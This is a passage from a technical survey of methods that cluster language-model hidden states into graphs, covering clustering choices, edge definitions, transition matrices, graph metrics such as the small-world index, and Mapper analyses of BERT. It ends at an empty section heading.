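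Its greatest limitation is memory. The usual implementation stores the distance between every pair of vectors, so doubling the data quadruples the memory. Dalvi and colleagues say that 200,000 vectors require about 400 gigabytes. They started with about 5 million tokens of news text and, to make the clustering feasible, dropped function words such as "the" and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. Their clusters therefore cover moderately rare content words, and a graph of ordinary running text would look different.

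### DBSCAN

DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) groups vectors that lie in dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The researcher sets a radius, ε, and a minimum number of points. A vector is a core point if at least that many vectors, including itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, and any other vector within ε of a core point joins that point's cluster. The remaining vectors are noise and belong to no cluster.

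With a minimum of two points, any radius from 0.2 up to just below 0.7 gives the three close pairs in the six-number example. A radius of 0.15 labels 0.9 and 1.1 as noise, and a radius of 0.8 joins all six values into one cluster. Because clusters grow from neighbor to neighbor, they can have any shape, such as a ring or a crescent, but a thin chain of vectors can also join two otherwise distinct groups.

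A single radius has to suit the whole dataset, which is hard when some regions are much denser than others. It also does not carry over between models, because vectors are packed much more closely in some models than in others. For vectors of unit length, a radius of 0.5 would put nearly all of them in one cluster if the average cosine similarity were 0.99, and could leave most of them as noise if the average were 0.2.

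Labeling some vectors as noise helps researchers find unusual ones, but it leaves gaps in the paths through a transition graph because those hidden states belong to no node. Researchers then have to either skip these tokens, which creates transitions between tokens that were not adjacent, or put all the noise in one node, which groups vectors that may have nothing in common.

### Learned codebooks

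Vector quantization replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. k-means does this too, with its centroids as the entries. In learned vector quantization, as researchers apply it to hidden states, a small neural network transforms the vectors while the codebook is being learned. (An older method of the same name trains its entries on labeled data.)

Yu and colleagues train such a system in the following steps:

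1. An encoder turns a hidden state h into a new vector, z.
2. The system finds the codebook vector e nearest to z.
3. A decoder uses e alone to produce an approximation, ĥ, of the original hidden state.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error, and moves each codebook vector toward the running average of the vectors assigned to it.

The quantity that training reduces is

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²

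The first term rewards codes that preserve information about the hidden state. The second keeps the encoder's output close to the code it uses. Choosing the nearest code is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so training skips it and passes the gradient from the decoder straight to the encoder. The boundaries between clusters are flat in the encoder's output space, but they may be curved in the original hidden-state space because the encoder can be nonlinear.

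Some codes can go unused throughout training. Yu and colleagues reset these dead codes to vectors that the codebook represents badly. They also choose starting entries that are far apart. In the six-number example, their rule would pick one of the two end values, then the other, and then 0.9 or 1.1, so k-means would start with one entry in each pair. Garg and colleagues start from k-means centroids instead. During training, they pick at random among the five nearest codes, with closer codes more likely, so more of the codebook comes into use.

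Speed is the clearest argument for codebooks over Ward's method. Yu and colleagues compared the methods on hidden states from Qwen2.5-3B. For 500,000 vectors, their codebook took about 9 minutes and 2.5 GB of GPU memory, while k-means took about 7 minutes and 17.5 GB. Ward's method took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors, needed 229 GB of RAM for 200,000, and failed on larger sets. The codebook's memory advantage over k-means is less fundamental because it comes from processing the data in small batches, which some versions of k-means also do.

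This approach requires a second network with its own settings, including the codebook size, the weight of the second term and the rule for resetting dead codes. Training also changes what a node represents. Garg and colleagues' decoder predicts the hidden states of a later layer, partly from the earlier layer's unquantized vectors. Two vectors can therefore share a code because they are similarly useful for that prediction, even if they aren't especially close in the original space.

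### How many nodes?

All of these methods except DBSCAN and agglomerative clustering with a distance threshold need a setting that fixes or limits the number of groups. People often choose it with the elbow method, which involves plotting the SSE against k and finding the point where the curve flattens. For the six numbers, the lowest possible SSE is 2.92 with one cluster, 0.75 with two, 0.03 with three and 0.01 with four, so the elbow is at three.

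Larger datasets are seldom so clear. The SSE falls as k rises even if there are no clusters, and how sharp a bend looks depends on the plot's scale. Schubert tested several formal versions of the elbow method on artificial data. Every version reported more than one cluster when the points were spread evenly over a region, where the right answer was one. All of them also failed on a dataset with 25 overlapping clusters.

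Having many dimensions makes it even harder to choose k from a bend in the SSE curve. Schubert cites a rule that the SSE of clusterless data falls in proportion to k^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 1,000 clusters would still leave a quarter of the original SSE, and the SSE would decline smoothly to that point. Real clusters would have to produce a bend large enough to stand out from this curve.

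The silhouette compares a vector's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the vector fits its cluster well, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. In the six-number example, the three pairs have an average silhouette of 0.83. The two bins average only 0.45, and 0.9 has a slightly negative value because it is closer on average to the other bin. Researchers usually choose the k with the highest average.

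This score favors compact, well-separated groups, so it can undervalue a long cluster or merge clusters that touch. On the dataset of 25 clusters, it selected 21. It cannot select one cluster, because b requires at least two. Schubert found that it selected four for the evenly spread points and three for points from a single bell-shaped cloud.

Two other criteria can return a single cluster. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes each additional cluster, and the gap statistic compares the SSE with that of random data. In Schubert's tests, a corrected version of BIC gave the right number of clusters for all five datasets. The gap statistic correctly returned one cluster for the bell-shaped cloud but split the evenly spread points. The datasets were small and artificial, so BIC may not work as well on hidden states, whose clusters need not be round.

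Dalvi and colleagues tried the elbow and silhouette methods to choose the number of clusters for BERT's hidden states and found neither reliable. They settled on 1,000 by inspection, to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) also found both methods unreliable and chose 1,000 by inspection. Its results changed little with other numbers of clusters, which is better evidence for its conclusions than for 1,000 being the right number.

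Reading the clusters is a useful check, but people can find clusters meaningful at several levels of detail. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators judged 243 of 279 clusters meaningful, and judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still be meaningful if merged with a sibling. A graph with far fewer nodes might therefore have passed the same check.

Another criterion is stability, which is how often pairs of vectors stay together when researchers repeat the clustering with different random seeds or samples of the data. The adjusted Rand index measures this with a correction for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means no more agreement than between random ones. If stability is low, individual nodes may depend on the starting point. High stability is weaker evidence that the groups are distinct, because an algorithm may cut a long, continuous cloud of vectors across the middle every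 time. Yu and colleagues ran their method with three seeds to measure the variation in their scores, not to choose the number of codes.

For codebooks, another clue is how evenly the codes are used. Garg and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which equals the number of codes if all are used equally and is lower if a few dominate. In one test, a codebook of 50 had a perplexity of 30, one of 400 had 139, and one of 1,200 had 185. Tripling the codebook from 400 to 1,200 added the equivalent of only 46 equally used codes. However, rarely used codes can still be useful, since they may represent rare but important cases.

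Researchers with a practical task can choose the number of states that performs best. Zhu and colleagues used 250 by default, after finding that more states improved the detection of false answers. This choice needs to be checked on separate test data, because the number may work well only on the examples used to select it. It also optimizes the graph for one purpose, and a graph with the best number of states for detecting errors could be too large for anyone to read.

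### Separate clusters or pieces of a cloud?

Most of these algorithms will divide even a continuous cloud of hidden states, although the word "cluster" suggests a dense group with emptier space around it. As Schubert points out, k-means always returns k clusters, which can give a false impression of success. The nodes of a continuous cloud are like the grid squares on a street map. They are useful for describing locations, but the boundaries between them do not mark real divisions, and choosing the number of nodes sets the resolution.

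In a transition graph, a move from 0.9 to 1.1 appears as a change of state because it crosses a boundary between bins, while a move from 0.2 to 0.9 doesn't, even though it is more than three times as far. If the hidden states form a continuous cloud, many transitions between neighboring nodes could be small movements across a boundary.

A region of low density between two clusters would be direct evidence that they are separate. One way to look for it is to draw a line through two neighboring centroids, project the vectors of both clusters onto it, and count how many fall in each interval. Two peaks with a valley between them suggest two clusters, but the clustering itself can create a valley. When points are spread evenly in a plane, k-means tends to produce roughly hexagonal cells, and two adjacent hexagons are only half as wide at their shared side as across their centers. The counts would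 therefore dip at the boundary even though the density was the same everywhere.

The valley therefore has to be deeper than the one the same procedure produces in comparable data without clusters. If k-means, a Gaussian mixture and DBSCAN all find the same groups, and DBSCAN does so over a wide range of radii, the groups are unlikely to be an artifact of one algorithm. A mixture should also predict new hidden states better than a single continuous distribution of similar flexibility. Better prediction alone would not prove that clusters exist, because several overlapping Gaussians can also fit one curved cloud.

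Meaningful labels also don't show whether nodes are separate clusters or pieces of a continuous region. Shafran and colleagues took 670 Gaussians from their mixtures of 8,000 and asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini whether each one shared a theme with its three nearest neighbors. For 61%, at least one neighbor did, and for 20%, all three did. For example, neighboring Gaussians for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger region for emotions. One theme therefore often extends over several nodes, but the test did not measure the density between them.

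### Assigning new vectors

Researchers often want to trace new text through an existing graph. To do this, they have to transform the new hidden states with the original mean, scaling and principal components. Recalculating these from the new data would change the coordinates, so the same hidden state could be assigned to a different node.

Researchers assign a new vector to a node by looking up its cell in a grid, finding the nearest centroid in k-means, calculating the probability that it belongs to each component of a Gaussian mixture, or running a codebook's encoder and finding the nearest code. They should use the same distance measure that formed the clusters. Yu and colleagues' k-means baseline assigns new vectors by cosine similarity, whereas standard k-means forms clusters by Euclidean distance. If the two measures are mixed, even a vector from the original data could be assigned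 to a different cluster, unless all the vectors and centroids have the same length.

Ward's method has no rule for assigning new vectors to clusters. Researchers can assign each new vector to the cluster with the nearest mean, although some of the original vectors may be closer to another cluster's mean than to their own. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* instead trains a classifier to predict the cluster from the vector, which adds the classifier's errors to any in the clustering. Standard DBSCAN also has no rule for new vectors, but a natural one is to assign a vector to a cluster if it lies within ε of one of that cluster's core points.

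The methods differ most for vectors that lie between groups or far from all of them. The table shows where two new values, 0.6 and 2.4, would go in the six-number example. The Gaussian mixture is the one described earlier, and DBSCAN uses a radius of 0.25 and a minimum of two points.

| Method | New value 0.6 | New value 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bins of width 1 | {0.1, 0.2, 0.9} | An empty bin with no node |
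| k-means, three clusters | {0.9, 1.1} | {1.8, 1.9} |
| Gaussian mixture | 56% middle group, 44% lowest | More than 99.9% highest group |
| DBSCAN | Noise | Noise |

The value 2.4 lies well outside the original data, but k-means still assigns it to a node, and the mixture does so with near certainty. A responsibility measures only how well one group fits relative to the others, so it can be high even when no group fits well. Researchers can catch such cases by recording the distance to the nearest centroid, or the overall density p(x), and leaving a vector unassigned if it is much less typical than the vectors used to build the graph.

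## What do the edges mean, and what can be measured on the graph?

Once every hidden state has a node, researchers have to choose a rule for joining the nodes. Suppose one node contains multiplications and another contains additions. An edge between them can mean four different things, depending on the rule:

| Type of edge | Direction | What the edge means |
|---|---|---|
| Shared members | None | At least one hidden state belongs to both nodes |
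| Succession | From earlier to later | The text moved directly from a multiplication to an addition |
| Layer to layer | From lower to higher layer | The same input was in one node at one layer and in the other node at a later layer |
| Similarity | Usually none | The two groups are close by some measure of distance |

None of these meanings implies another. Additions might follow multiplications in every solution even if the two centroids are far apart.

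### Overlap, succession and similarity

Shared-member edges require overlapping groups, so standard k-means cannot produce them, but Mapper can because its slices overlap. In a Mapper graph of BERT's third layer from *TopoAct* (2019), a node of general adjectives branches into a group of size words, such as "bigger", and a group with "better" and "best". The user sets the amount of overlap, 30% in this case, so two nodes may lack an edge only because the overlap was small. Large nodes also tend to share more members. One correction is to divide the number of shared members by the number of distinct members across both nodes. If nodes of 40 and 60 vectors share 10, the edge weight is 10/90, or about 0.11.

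A succession edge records only order. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026), for example, clusters the steps of written reasoning and treats the order of the clusters as a sequence of states. If a solution abandons step 11 and returns to the result of step 3 in step 12, the succession edge still runs from step 11 to step 12. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) instead uses edges for logical relations between written steps, so its graphs can connect steps that are far apart in the text. Drawing these edges requires judging what each step means.

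Similarity edges depend on a distance measure and a rule for how close two nodes must be to connect. A fixed threshold can leave some nodes without edges, while a nearest-neighbor rule gives every node an edge, even one that is far from all the others. The nearest-neighbor relation can also be one-sided. For centroids at 0, 1 and 3, the nearest neighbor of 3 is 1, but the nearest neighbor of 1 is 0. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) connects attention heads with similar activity by keeping a fixed share of all possible pairs, starting with the most similar. Graphs of the same size then have the same number of edges, which hides any difference in how similar their heads are overall.

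*StructLens* (2026) joins each token in a layer to the most similar token before it, which produces a tree. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) applies the same method with the weight

w = 1 / (1 + ‖x − y‖)

where x and y are the hidden states of two tokens. Doubling all the vectors changes every weight but not their ranking, so the tree stays the same. Any measure that adds up the weights would change.

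Similarity between learned features in different layers is weak evidence that one influences the other. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two such features can have similar directions without being active on the same tokens, let alone affecting each other.

### From one layer to the next

Layer-to-layer edges have a longer history in image recognition. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues, 2021) applied them to convolutional neural networks, which hold one activation vector for each image location at each layer. A location's vector depends on a patch of the layer below, called its receptive field. The researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture to each of several layers, called the clusters visual words, and counted how often each lower-layer word appeared in the receptive field of each upper-layer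 word.

For an upper word s and a lower word t, the score of an edge is

score = Q × log [P(t | s) / P(t)]

where Q is the number of times t appears beneath s in the images under study, P(t | s) is the share of locations beneath s that contain t, and P(t) is its share of locations in general. If t fills 20% of the locations beneath s but only 5% in general, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. If the two shares are equal, the score is 0. To build the graph, the researchers started from the predicted class, kept the highest-scoring words in the layer below, and repeated this down to the lowest layer.

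The VGG-16 network's graph for pineapples had three main words in the top convolutional layer, which the researchers labeled as a grassy head, a pineapple body and a rough texture with a round edge. The grassy head led down to vegetation, and vegetation led down to green textures and diagonal lines. The researchers also made a graph for a single pineapple photograph that the network had classified as a swing. That graph's main words were vertical ropes, sand and foliage, which may explain the mistake.

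The probabilities run from the upper word to the lower one. Almost every grassy head could contain vegetation even if very little vegetation belonged to a pineapple. The score also treats locations as independent, although neighboring patches of an image tend to look alike, so a large area of grass counts as many separate pieces of evidence. Only an intervention could show whether the ropes caused the wrong answer.

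*PathFinder* (2022) uses a simpler edge weight, the number of training examples that fall in both clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, extended this approach to a transformer that classifies images. They clustered its activations at three blocks and at the final classification layer, using 20 clusters for each block and 100 for the final layer, and recorded each image's route as a sequence of four clusters. Of the 800,000 possible routes, only 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. Some of that concentration would occur even if the layers were unrelated, because routes through large clusters would still be common.

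A better test of the method used a small convolutional network with a known flaw. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained it on pictures in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when they randomized the patch colors. Of the 4,578 images in one of the main routes, 4,576 had blue patches, so the routes did reveal the cue the network relied on.

In another test, on hair color, the researchers predicted a network's output correctly 71% of the time from five clusters in the final layer, and 81% of the time when they added the clusters from earlier layers. The final layer's full activations already determine the output, so the earlier clusters can help only because five clusters are a coarse summary of those activations. The gain is therefore not evidence that the earlier clusters affect the output directly. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the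 routes as statistical correlation, not causal proof.

In a language model, a route can follow one token through the layers. Much of the token's vector carries over from each layer to the next, so a heavy edge may mean only that little changed. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) notes that most learned features in the residual stream stay much the same from layer to layer. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) averages a prompt's hidden states at each layer and measures the path of that average without using clusters.

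### Transition probabilities

Suppose a model's reasoning visits nodes A, B, C, A and D, in that order. The graph has four nodes and four directed edges: A→B, B→C, C→A and A→D. If n(i, j) is the number of moves from node i to node j, the estimated transition probability is

P(i, j) = n(i, j) / Σ n(i, k)

where the sum runs over all nodes k. The path leaves A twice, once for B and once for D, so each of those moves has probability one half. These probabilities form the transition matrix:

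| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for D is empty because the path ends there. With several texts, researchers add up the moves within each text but leave out the jump from the end of one text to the start of the next.

A single solution provides far too little data to estimate transition probabilities reliably. If a transition occurs in one of two moves, a standard 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 1% to 99%. If it occurs in 30 of 40 moves, the interval is about 59% to 87%. The data needed grows quickly with the size of the graph, because N nodes have N² possible transitions, or 40,000 for 200 nodes. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) maps people's stories, not a model's reasoning, onto a 20-by-20 grid, whose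 400 cells have 160,000 possible transitions. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) finds that estimates from counting get worse as the number of states grows.

### What a Markov chain forgets

A transition matrix becomes a predictive model if the next node depends only on the current one. This is the first-order Markov assumption:

P(next node | all nodes so far) = P(next node | current node)

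In the example, the first visit to A led to B, and the second, which came after C, led to D. The matrix gives each move a probability of one half on both visits because it doesn't record how the path reached A.

Suppose the model always goes around the loop exactly once before moving to D. The matrix would be the same, but the Markov chain would go straight from A to D half the time, around the loop once a quarter of the time, and around it more than once in the remaining quarter. The chain's average of one loop would be correct, but most of the individual solutions it generates would have the wrong number of loops.

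A second-order chain predicts the next node from the last two, so it can capture that A leads to D when the path came from C. But with 200 nodes, it needs probabilities for 200³ = 8 million combinations, most of which would never occur in the data.

A transformer's next step can depend on everything in its context. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) describes a language model as a Markov chain in which each state includes all the hidden states so far. Such a state practically never occurs twice, so there would be no repeated transitions to count. Grouping hidden states makes counting possible, but it discards differences that may determine the next step.

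Researchers can test how much this matters by fitting chains of different orders and comparing their predictions on new sequences. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, did this with small transformers trained on sequences generated by a process with four hidden states, so the true transition matrix was known. X grouped the transformers' activations into four k-means clusters.

When the visible symbols gave clear clues to the hidden states, predicting without history left an error of 1.371 nats (a unit of information). Using the current cluster reduced the error to 1.266, and using the last two clusters reduced it to 1.256, so a first-order chain, which uses only the current cluster, captured most of the improvement. When the clues were poor, the current cluster gave almost no improvement, even though the underlying process still had four states.

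Even in the easy case, the recovered transitions were not evidence of learning, because an untrained transformer did almost as well as the trained models. The average divergence from the true matrix was 0.114 for trained models and 0.120 for the untrained one, compared with 0.379 with shuffled cluster labels. With clues of medium quality, training did make a difference, with a divergence of 0.221 for trained models and 0.271 for untrained ones. X concludes that the results do not support describing large language models as machines that move between a few states.

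### Cycles, distances and clustering

The example contains one cycle, A→B→C→A. Researchers usually count revisits in reasoning graphs, and the example has one, to A. Minegishi and colleagues define the cycle count as the largest number of revisits to any one node, but their sample code counts revisits to the first node that repeats. For the sequence A, B, A, C, D, C, E, C, the definition gives two (the revisits to C), but the code gives one (the revisit to A).

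Revisits also become likely in long texts. A path among 200 nodes that moved to a different node at each step, chosen uniformly at random, would have about an even chance of a revisit within 18 steps. The choice of nodes also affects these measures. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, calculate them from sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent the meaning of text. They warn that changing the embedding model, the division into steps or the distance measure can create or remove cycles without changing the logic of the text.

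This effect can be strong in their procedure, which clusters each solution separately, with a limit of 200 clusters or the number of steps, whichever is smaller. In a solution of up to 200 steps, each step would normally get its own node, so no node could be revisited unless some steps were identical. Minegishi and colleagues avoid this by using one set of nodes for all their questions.

The distance d(u, v) is the length of the shortest directed path from node u to node v. The diameter is the largest of these distances, and the average path length is their mean:

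diameter = max d(u, v)

L = Σ d(u, v) / R

Both include only pairs in which the path can reach v from u, and R is the number of such pairs. If every edge in the example has length 1, the distances are:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | – | 2 |
| D | – | – | – | – |

The diameter is 3, the distance from B to D. The nine distances add up to 15, so the average path length is 15/9 = 5/3.

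The clustering coefficient measures how often a node's neighbors are also neighbors of each other. (It has nothing to do with the clustering that forms the nodes.) It ignores the direction of edges. If node i has n neighbors with e edges among them, then

C(i) = 2e / (n(n − 1))

A has three neighbors, B, C and D, and only one of the three possible edges among them exists, so its coefficient is 1/3. B and C each have two neighbors that are joined, so theirs is 1. D has only one neighbor, which leaves its coefficient undefined. The average for the other three nodes is

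C = (1/3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 7/9

Huang and colleagues count a node like D as 0, which would lower the average to 7/12. Two papers can therefore report different averages for the same graph.

### The small-world index

A small-world graph has tightly connected neighborhoods but short paths between most of its nodes. Social networks are the classic example, since a person's friends often know each other, yet a short chain of acquaintances links most strangers. The small-world index compares both properties with those of a random graph:

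S = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

A common reading, which *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) follows, is that a value above 1 is evidence of small-world structure.

Minegishi and colleagues estimate the random values with two formulas:

C_rand = K / (N − 1)

L_rand = ln N / ln K

N is the number of nodes, and K is the average number of neighbors. The first formula is the chance that two given nodes share an edge. The second holds if each step from a node reaches about K times as many nodes as the step before, so that reaching all N nodes takes about ln N / ln K steps.

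In the example, N is 4 and the nodes have 3, 2, 2 and 1 neighbors, so K is 2. This gives C_rand = 2/3 and L_rand = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. The index is

S = (7/9 ÷ 2/3) / (5/3 ÷ 2) = (7/6) / (5/6) = 1.4

By the usual reading, this is a small-world graph. Now suppose every edge is 2 units long. The average path length doubles to 10/3, and the diameter to 6. The clustering coefficient doesn't change because it ignores length, and neither does L_rand, because it counts steps. The index becomes

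S = (7/6) / (10/3 ÷ 2) = 0.7

The same four connections no longer qualify as a small world. Multiplying all edge lengths by a number divides the index by that number.

This problem affects real reasoning graphs because Minegishi and colleagues measure edge length as the distance between centroids, which depends on the scale of the activations. If hidden states grow by a factor of 4.4 from one layer to another and the centroids spread out in proportion, the diameter is multiplied by 4.4 and the index is divided by 4.4, even though the connections stay the same. Growing hidden states could therefore produce the larger diameters that Minegishi and colleagues found in deeper layers, without any wider exploration of ideas.

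Counting every edge as one step removes the problem but ignores how far apart the nodes are. Researchers can keep the relative distances by dividing each edge's length by the average edge length in its graph, which restores the index of 1.4 in the example. This also removes real differences in overall spread, so it makes sense to report the average edge length separately.

### Graphs with few nodes

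The random-graph formulas are approximations for large graphs with many connections, and a single solution may visit only a handful of nodes. There are 15 ways to place four edges among four labeled nodes. Three form a square, which has a clustering coefficient of 0, and the other 12 form a triangle with a tail, like the example, with a coefficient of 7/9. The true average is therefore 0.62, while the formula gives 2/3. The error for path length is larger. Without edge directions, all 15 graphs have an average path length of 4/3, but the formula gives 2. With the exact values, the example's index falls from 1.4 to 1.0.

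Part of this change comes from comparing directed paths in the real graph with undirected paths in the random ones. With undirected paths in both, the index is 1.25. Even then, the index can take only two values for a graph of this size, 0 for the square and 1.25 for the triangle with a tail, so it shows only whether the graph contains a triangle.

The formulas can fail altogether in smaller graphs. The sequence A, B, A gives a graph with two nodes that have one neighbor each, so K is 1, ln K is 0 and L_rand is undefined. Tan and colleagues' code then returns an index of 0. The index is also 0 for any graph without a triangle, including a path that never revisits a node. An average over many short solutions can therefore depend mainly on how many of their graphs contain a triangle.

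Even with more nodes, the baseline is not fully suitable, because a graph traced by one path is always connected, whereas about 13% of the nodes in a large random graph with an average of two neighbors have no edges. Huang and colleagues avoid the formulas by repeatedly swapping edges in the real graph, keeping each node's number of neighbors the same, and measuring the resulting graphs. They also replace average path length with global efficiency, the average of 1/d(u, v) over all pairs of nodes, where unconnected pairs count as 0.

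Edge swapping suits their graphs, which have hundreds of attention heads as nodes, but it doesn't work on very small graphs. In the four-node example, no swap is possible without duplicating an existing edge, so every "random" graph would be identical to the original and the index would always be 1.

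## What do Mapper graphs reveal about language models?

A Mapper graph shows which groups of hidden states overlap and which are separate. Researchers have applied it mostly to BERT and related models. In these models, early layers tend to group hidden states by word, and later layers group them by meaning or by the categories of a task. The number and size of the groups depend heavily on the settings the researcher chooses.

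### From slices to a graph

Mapper starts with a lens, a function f that gives each vector a number. The lens could be the vector's length, its position along the first principal component, or its distance from the center of the data. The researcher covers the range of the lens with overlapping intervals V₁, V₂, … and collects the vectors that belong to each one:

slice j = {x : f(x) is in Vⱼ}

A clustering algorithm, usually DBSCAN, then runs on each slice separately. It compares the full vectors, so two vectors with the same lens value can fall into different clusters. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge connects two nodes if they share at least one vector.

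This example reuses the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8 and 1.9, and the lens is the value itself. The intervals run from 0 to 1.2 and from 0.8 to 2.0, and the clustering joins points less than 0.3 apart.

| Interval | Values in the slice | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 | {0.1, 0.2} and {0.9, 1.1} |
| 0.8 to 2.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.8, 1.9 | {0.9, 1.1} and {1.8, 1.9} |

The graph has four nodes and one edge, which joins the two copies of {0.9, 1.1}. It has three connected components (sets of nodes linked by paths), one for each close pair. The number of components is a better guide to the number of groups here than the number of nodes.

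Bins of width 1 separated 0.9 from 1.1, and the overlap between slices reconnects them. If those bins were the slices, the graph would have four nodes and no edges.

The lens does little in this example because the data have only one dimension. Now suppose the vectors form a ring, the lens is height, and there are three intervals. The top and bottom slices each contain one arc, and the middle slice contains two, one on each side. Each side arc shares points with the top and bottom arcs, so the graph is a loop of four nodes. k-means could find the same four arcs, but it would not connect them.

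For language models, the usual lens is vector length. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues justify this choice in *Explainable Mapper* by treating length as a measure of how strongly a token activates the model. That is debatable, since a transformer's normalization steps discard nearly all information about length. Mapper also scales its intervals to the range of lengths, so even a small difference in length can put two similar vectors into different slices.

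Ball Mapper needs no lens. It covers the data with balls of a single radius, treats each ball as a node, and joins balls that share points. One procedure centers a ball on one point, then centers another on an uncovered point, and repeats until every point is covered. If it uses a radius of 0.75, starts at 0.1 and works upward, the six values give the balls {0.1, 0.2}, {0.2, 0.9, 1.1} and {1.1, 1.8, 1.9}, which form a chain. If it starts at 1.1 instead, the balls are {0.9, 1.1, 1.8}, {0.1, 0.2} and {1.8, 1.9}, and {0.1, 0.2} has no edge because it shares no points with the others. The graph depends on the radius and can also depend on the order of the points.

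Yan and colleagues applied both Mapper with a lens and Ball Mapper to the final layer of BERT, which they had trained to classify prepositions. Both versions grouped most words by their role in the sentence, but the connections inside each component were more complicated with Ball Mapper. The researchers focus on the lens version because it has a stronger theoretical basis and has been used in this field for longer.

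### Early work on BERT

This line of work began with *TopoAct*, a tool mainly for image classifiers that also covered BERT. *TopoAct* built graphs for all 12 of BERT's layers, using vectors for 81,857 tokens from 4,780 English sentences. In the last layer, a chain of nodes that mixed "me" and "my" split into a branch for each word. One sentence in the "my" branch contained "riding on me bike", where a dialect speaker uses "me" to mean "my". BERT apparently represented that token by its function in the sentence rather than its spelling.

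Layer 9 had similar branches. One separated "in" used for time from "in" used for place, and another separated the water of seas and waves from the water in recipes. An expert in language processing found these examples while exploring the graphs, so they show that such branches exist but not how common they are.

Rathore, Zhou and other members of the group (2022) then followed BERT through fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, in *TopoBERT*. They trained three models to label prepositions with roles such as time or cause, or to label the grammatical relation between two words. They saved BERT every five updates and built a graph for each saved version, using vector length as the lens, 50 intervals, 50% overlap and DBSCAN for clustering.

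Before fine-tuning on preposition roles, the graphs for layers 9 and 12 each had one large chain of mostly mixed nodes and many isolated ones. Afterwards they had separate chains, most of which contained a single role. Layer 1 hardly changed. To measure this, Rathore and colleagues defined the purity of a node as

purity = 1 − H(node) / H(even)

where H(node) is the entropy of the labels in the node, a measure of how mixed they are, and H(even) is the entropy if all labels were equally common. A node with only one label has a purity of 1, and an even mixture has a purity of 0.

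Average purity in layer 9 rose with the model's accuracy on new examples during training, with a correlation of 0.93. This is weaker evidence of a connection than it looks, because both quantities climb quickly at first and then level off, and two curves of that shape correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

A second test gives better evidence because it makes a prediction for each example. Rathore and colleagues attached each new example to the node of its nearest training example. If that node was pure, they predicted that the model would classify the new example correctly. The model was right about 80% of the time, so always predicting success would be right equally often. When the purity rule predicted success, it was right more often than that, but it also predicted failure for some examples that the model classified correctly. The researchers did not compare the rule with the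 model's own confidence, which might predict errors just as well.

The graphs could also suggest why a model made mistakes. One chain mixed the roles "Cost", "Possession" and "Theme", and its sentences were all about money. BERT-Tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, had several large mixed chains where the bigger models had pure ones.

*TopoAct* and *TopoBERT* are now mainly of historical interest. They cover small models from 2018 and 2019, and later tools from the same laboratory at the University of Utah repeat and extend their analyses. The laboratory also helped build *Explainable Mapper* and *TopoAlign*, so most of the evidence on this subject comes from one group.

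### Descriptions written by a language model

Reading a Mapper graph is slow because a researcher has to go through the sentences in a node, guess what they have in common, and then do the same for the neighboring nodes. *Explainable Mapper* (2025, revised 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a first draft of these interpretations. It covers BERT, BERT-Tiny, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, which all process text in both directions.

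The study uses two datasets. One has 4,282 prepositions in context, which Yan and colleagues used to fine-tune BERT. The other has 27,504 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the CIA World Factbook, which they ran through BERT and ModernBERT without fine-tuning.

Mapper graphs show how a fine-tuned BERT model separates uses of "since" that refer to time ("since Monday") from those that give a reason ("since you asked"). In layer 1, the two meanings shared nodes. In layer 6, they lay toward opposite ends of one path, with mixed nodes between them. By layer 12, they were in separate components, along with other words that had the same roles.

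For the possessive pronouns in layer 4, the Mapper graph had a separate node for each word but kept all six in one component, so it showed both that the words differ and that they are related. By contrast, a plot of the first two principal components of the same data mixed "my", "your" and "our" in one region and "her", "his" and "their" in another. UMAP, which draws similar vectors near each other, split the six words into five mostly separate clusters.

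The Mapper graph of ModernBERT's final layer had one large component that grouped "economy" and "GDP" with "tourism" and "agriculture", whereas BERT's had several medium-sized ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that ModernBERT may connect ideas across subjects more than BERT does. ModernBERT's vectors may instead be packed more evenly, so that DBSCAN links more of them into one cluster, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

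BERT's graphs of the Factbook data were mostly fragments. Yan and colleagues report an average of 823 nodes and 487 components per layer, or about 1.7 nodes per component. With so few connections between clusters, a researcher can learn little from paths through the graph. The preposition graphs were better connected, with about 6.4 nodes per component.

### How the descriptions are tested

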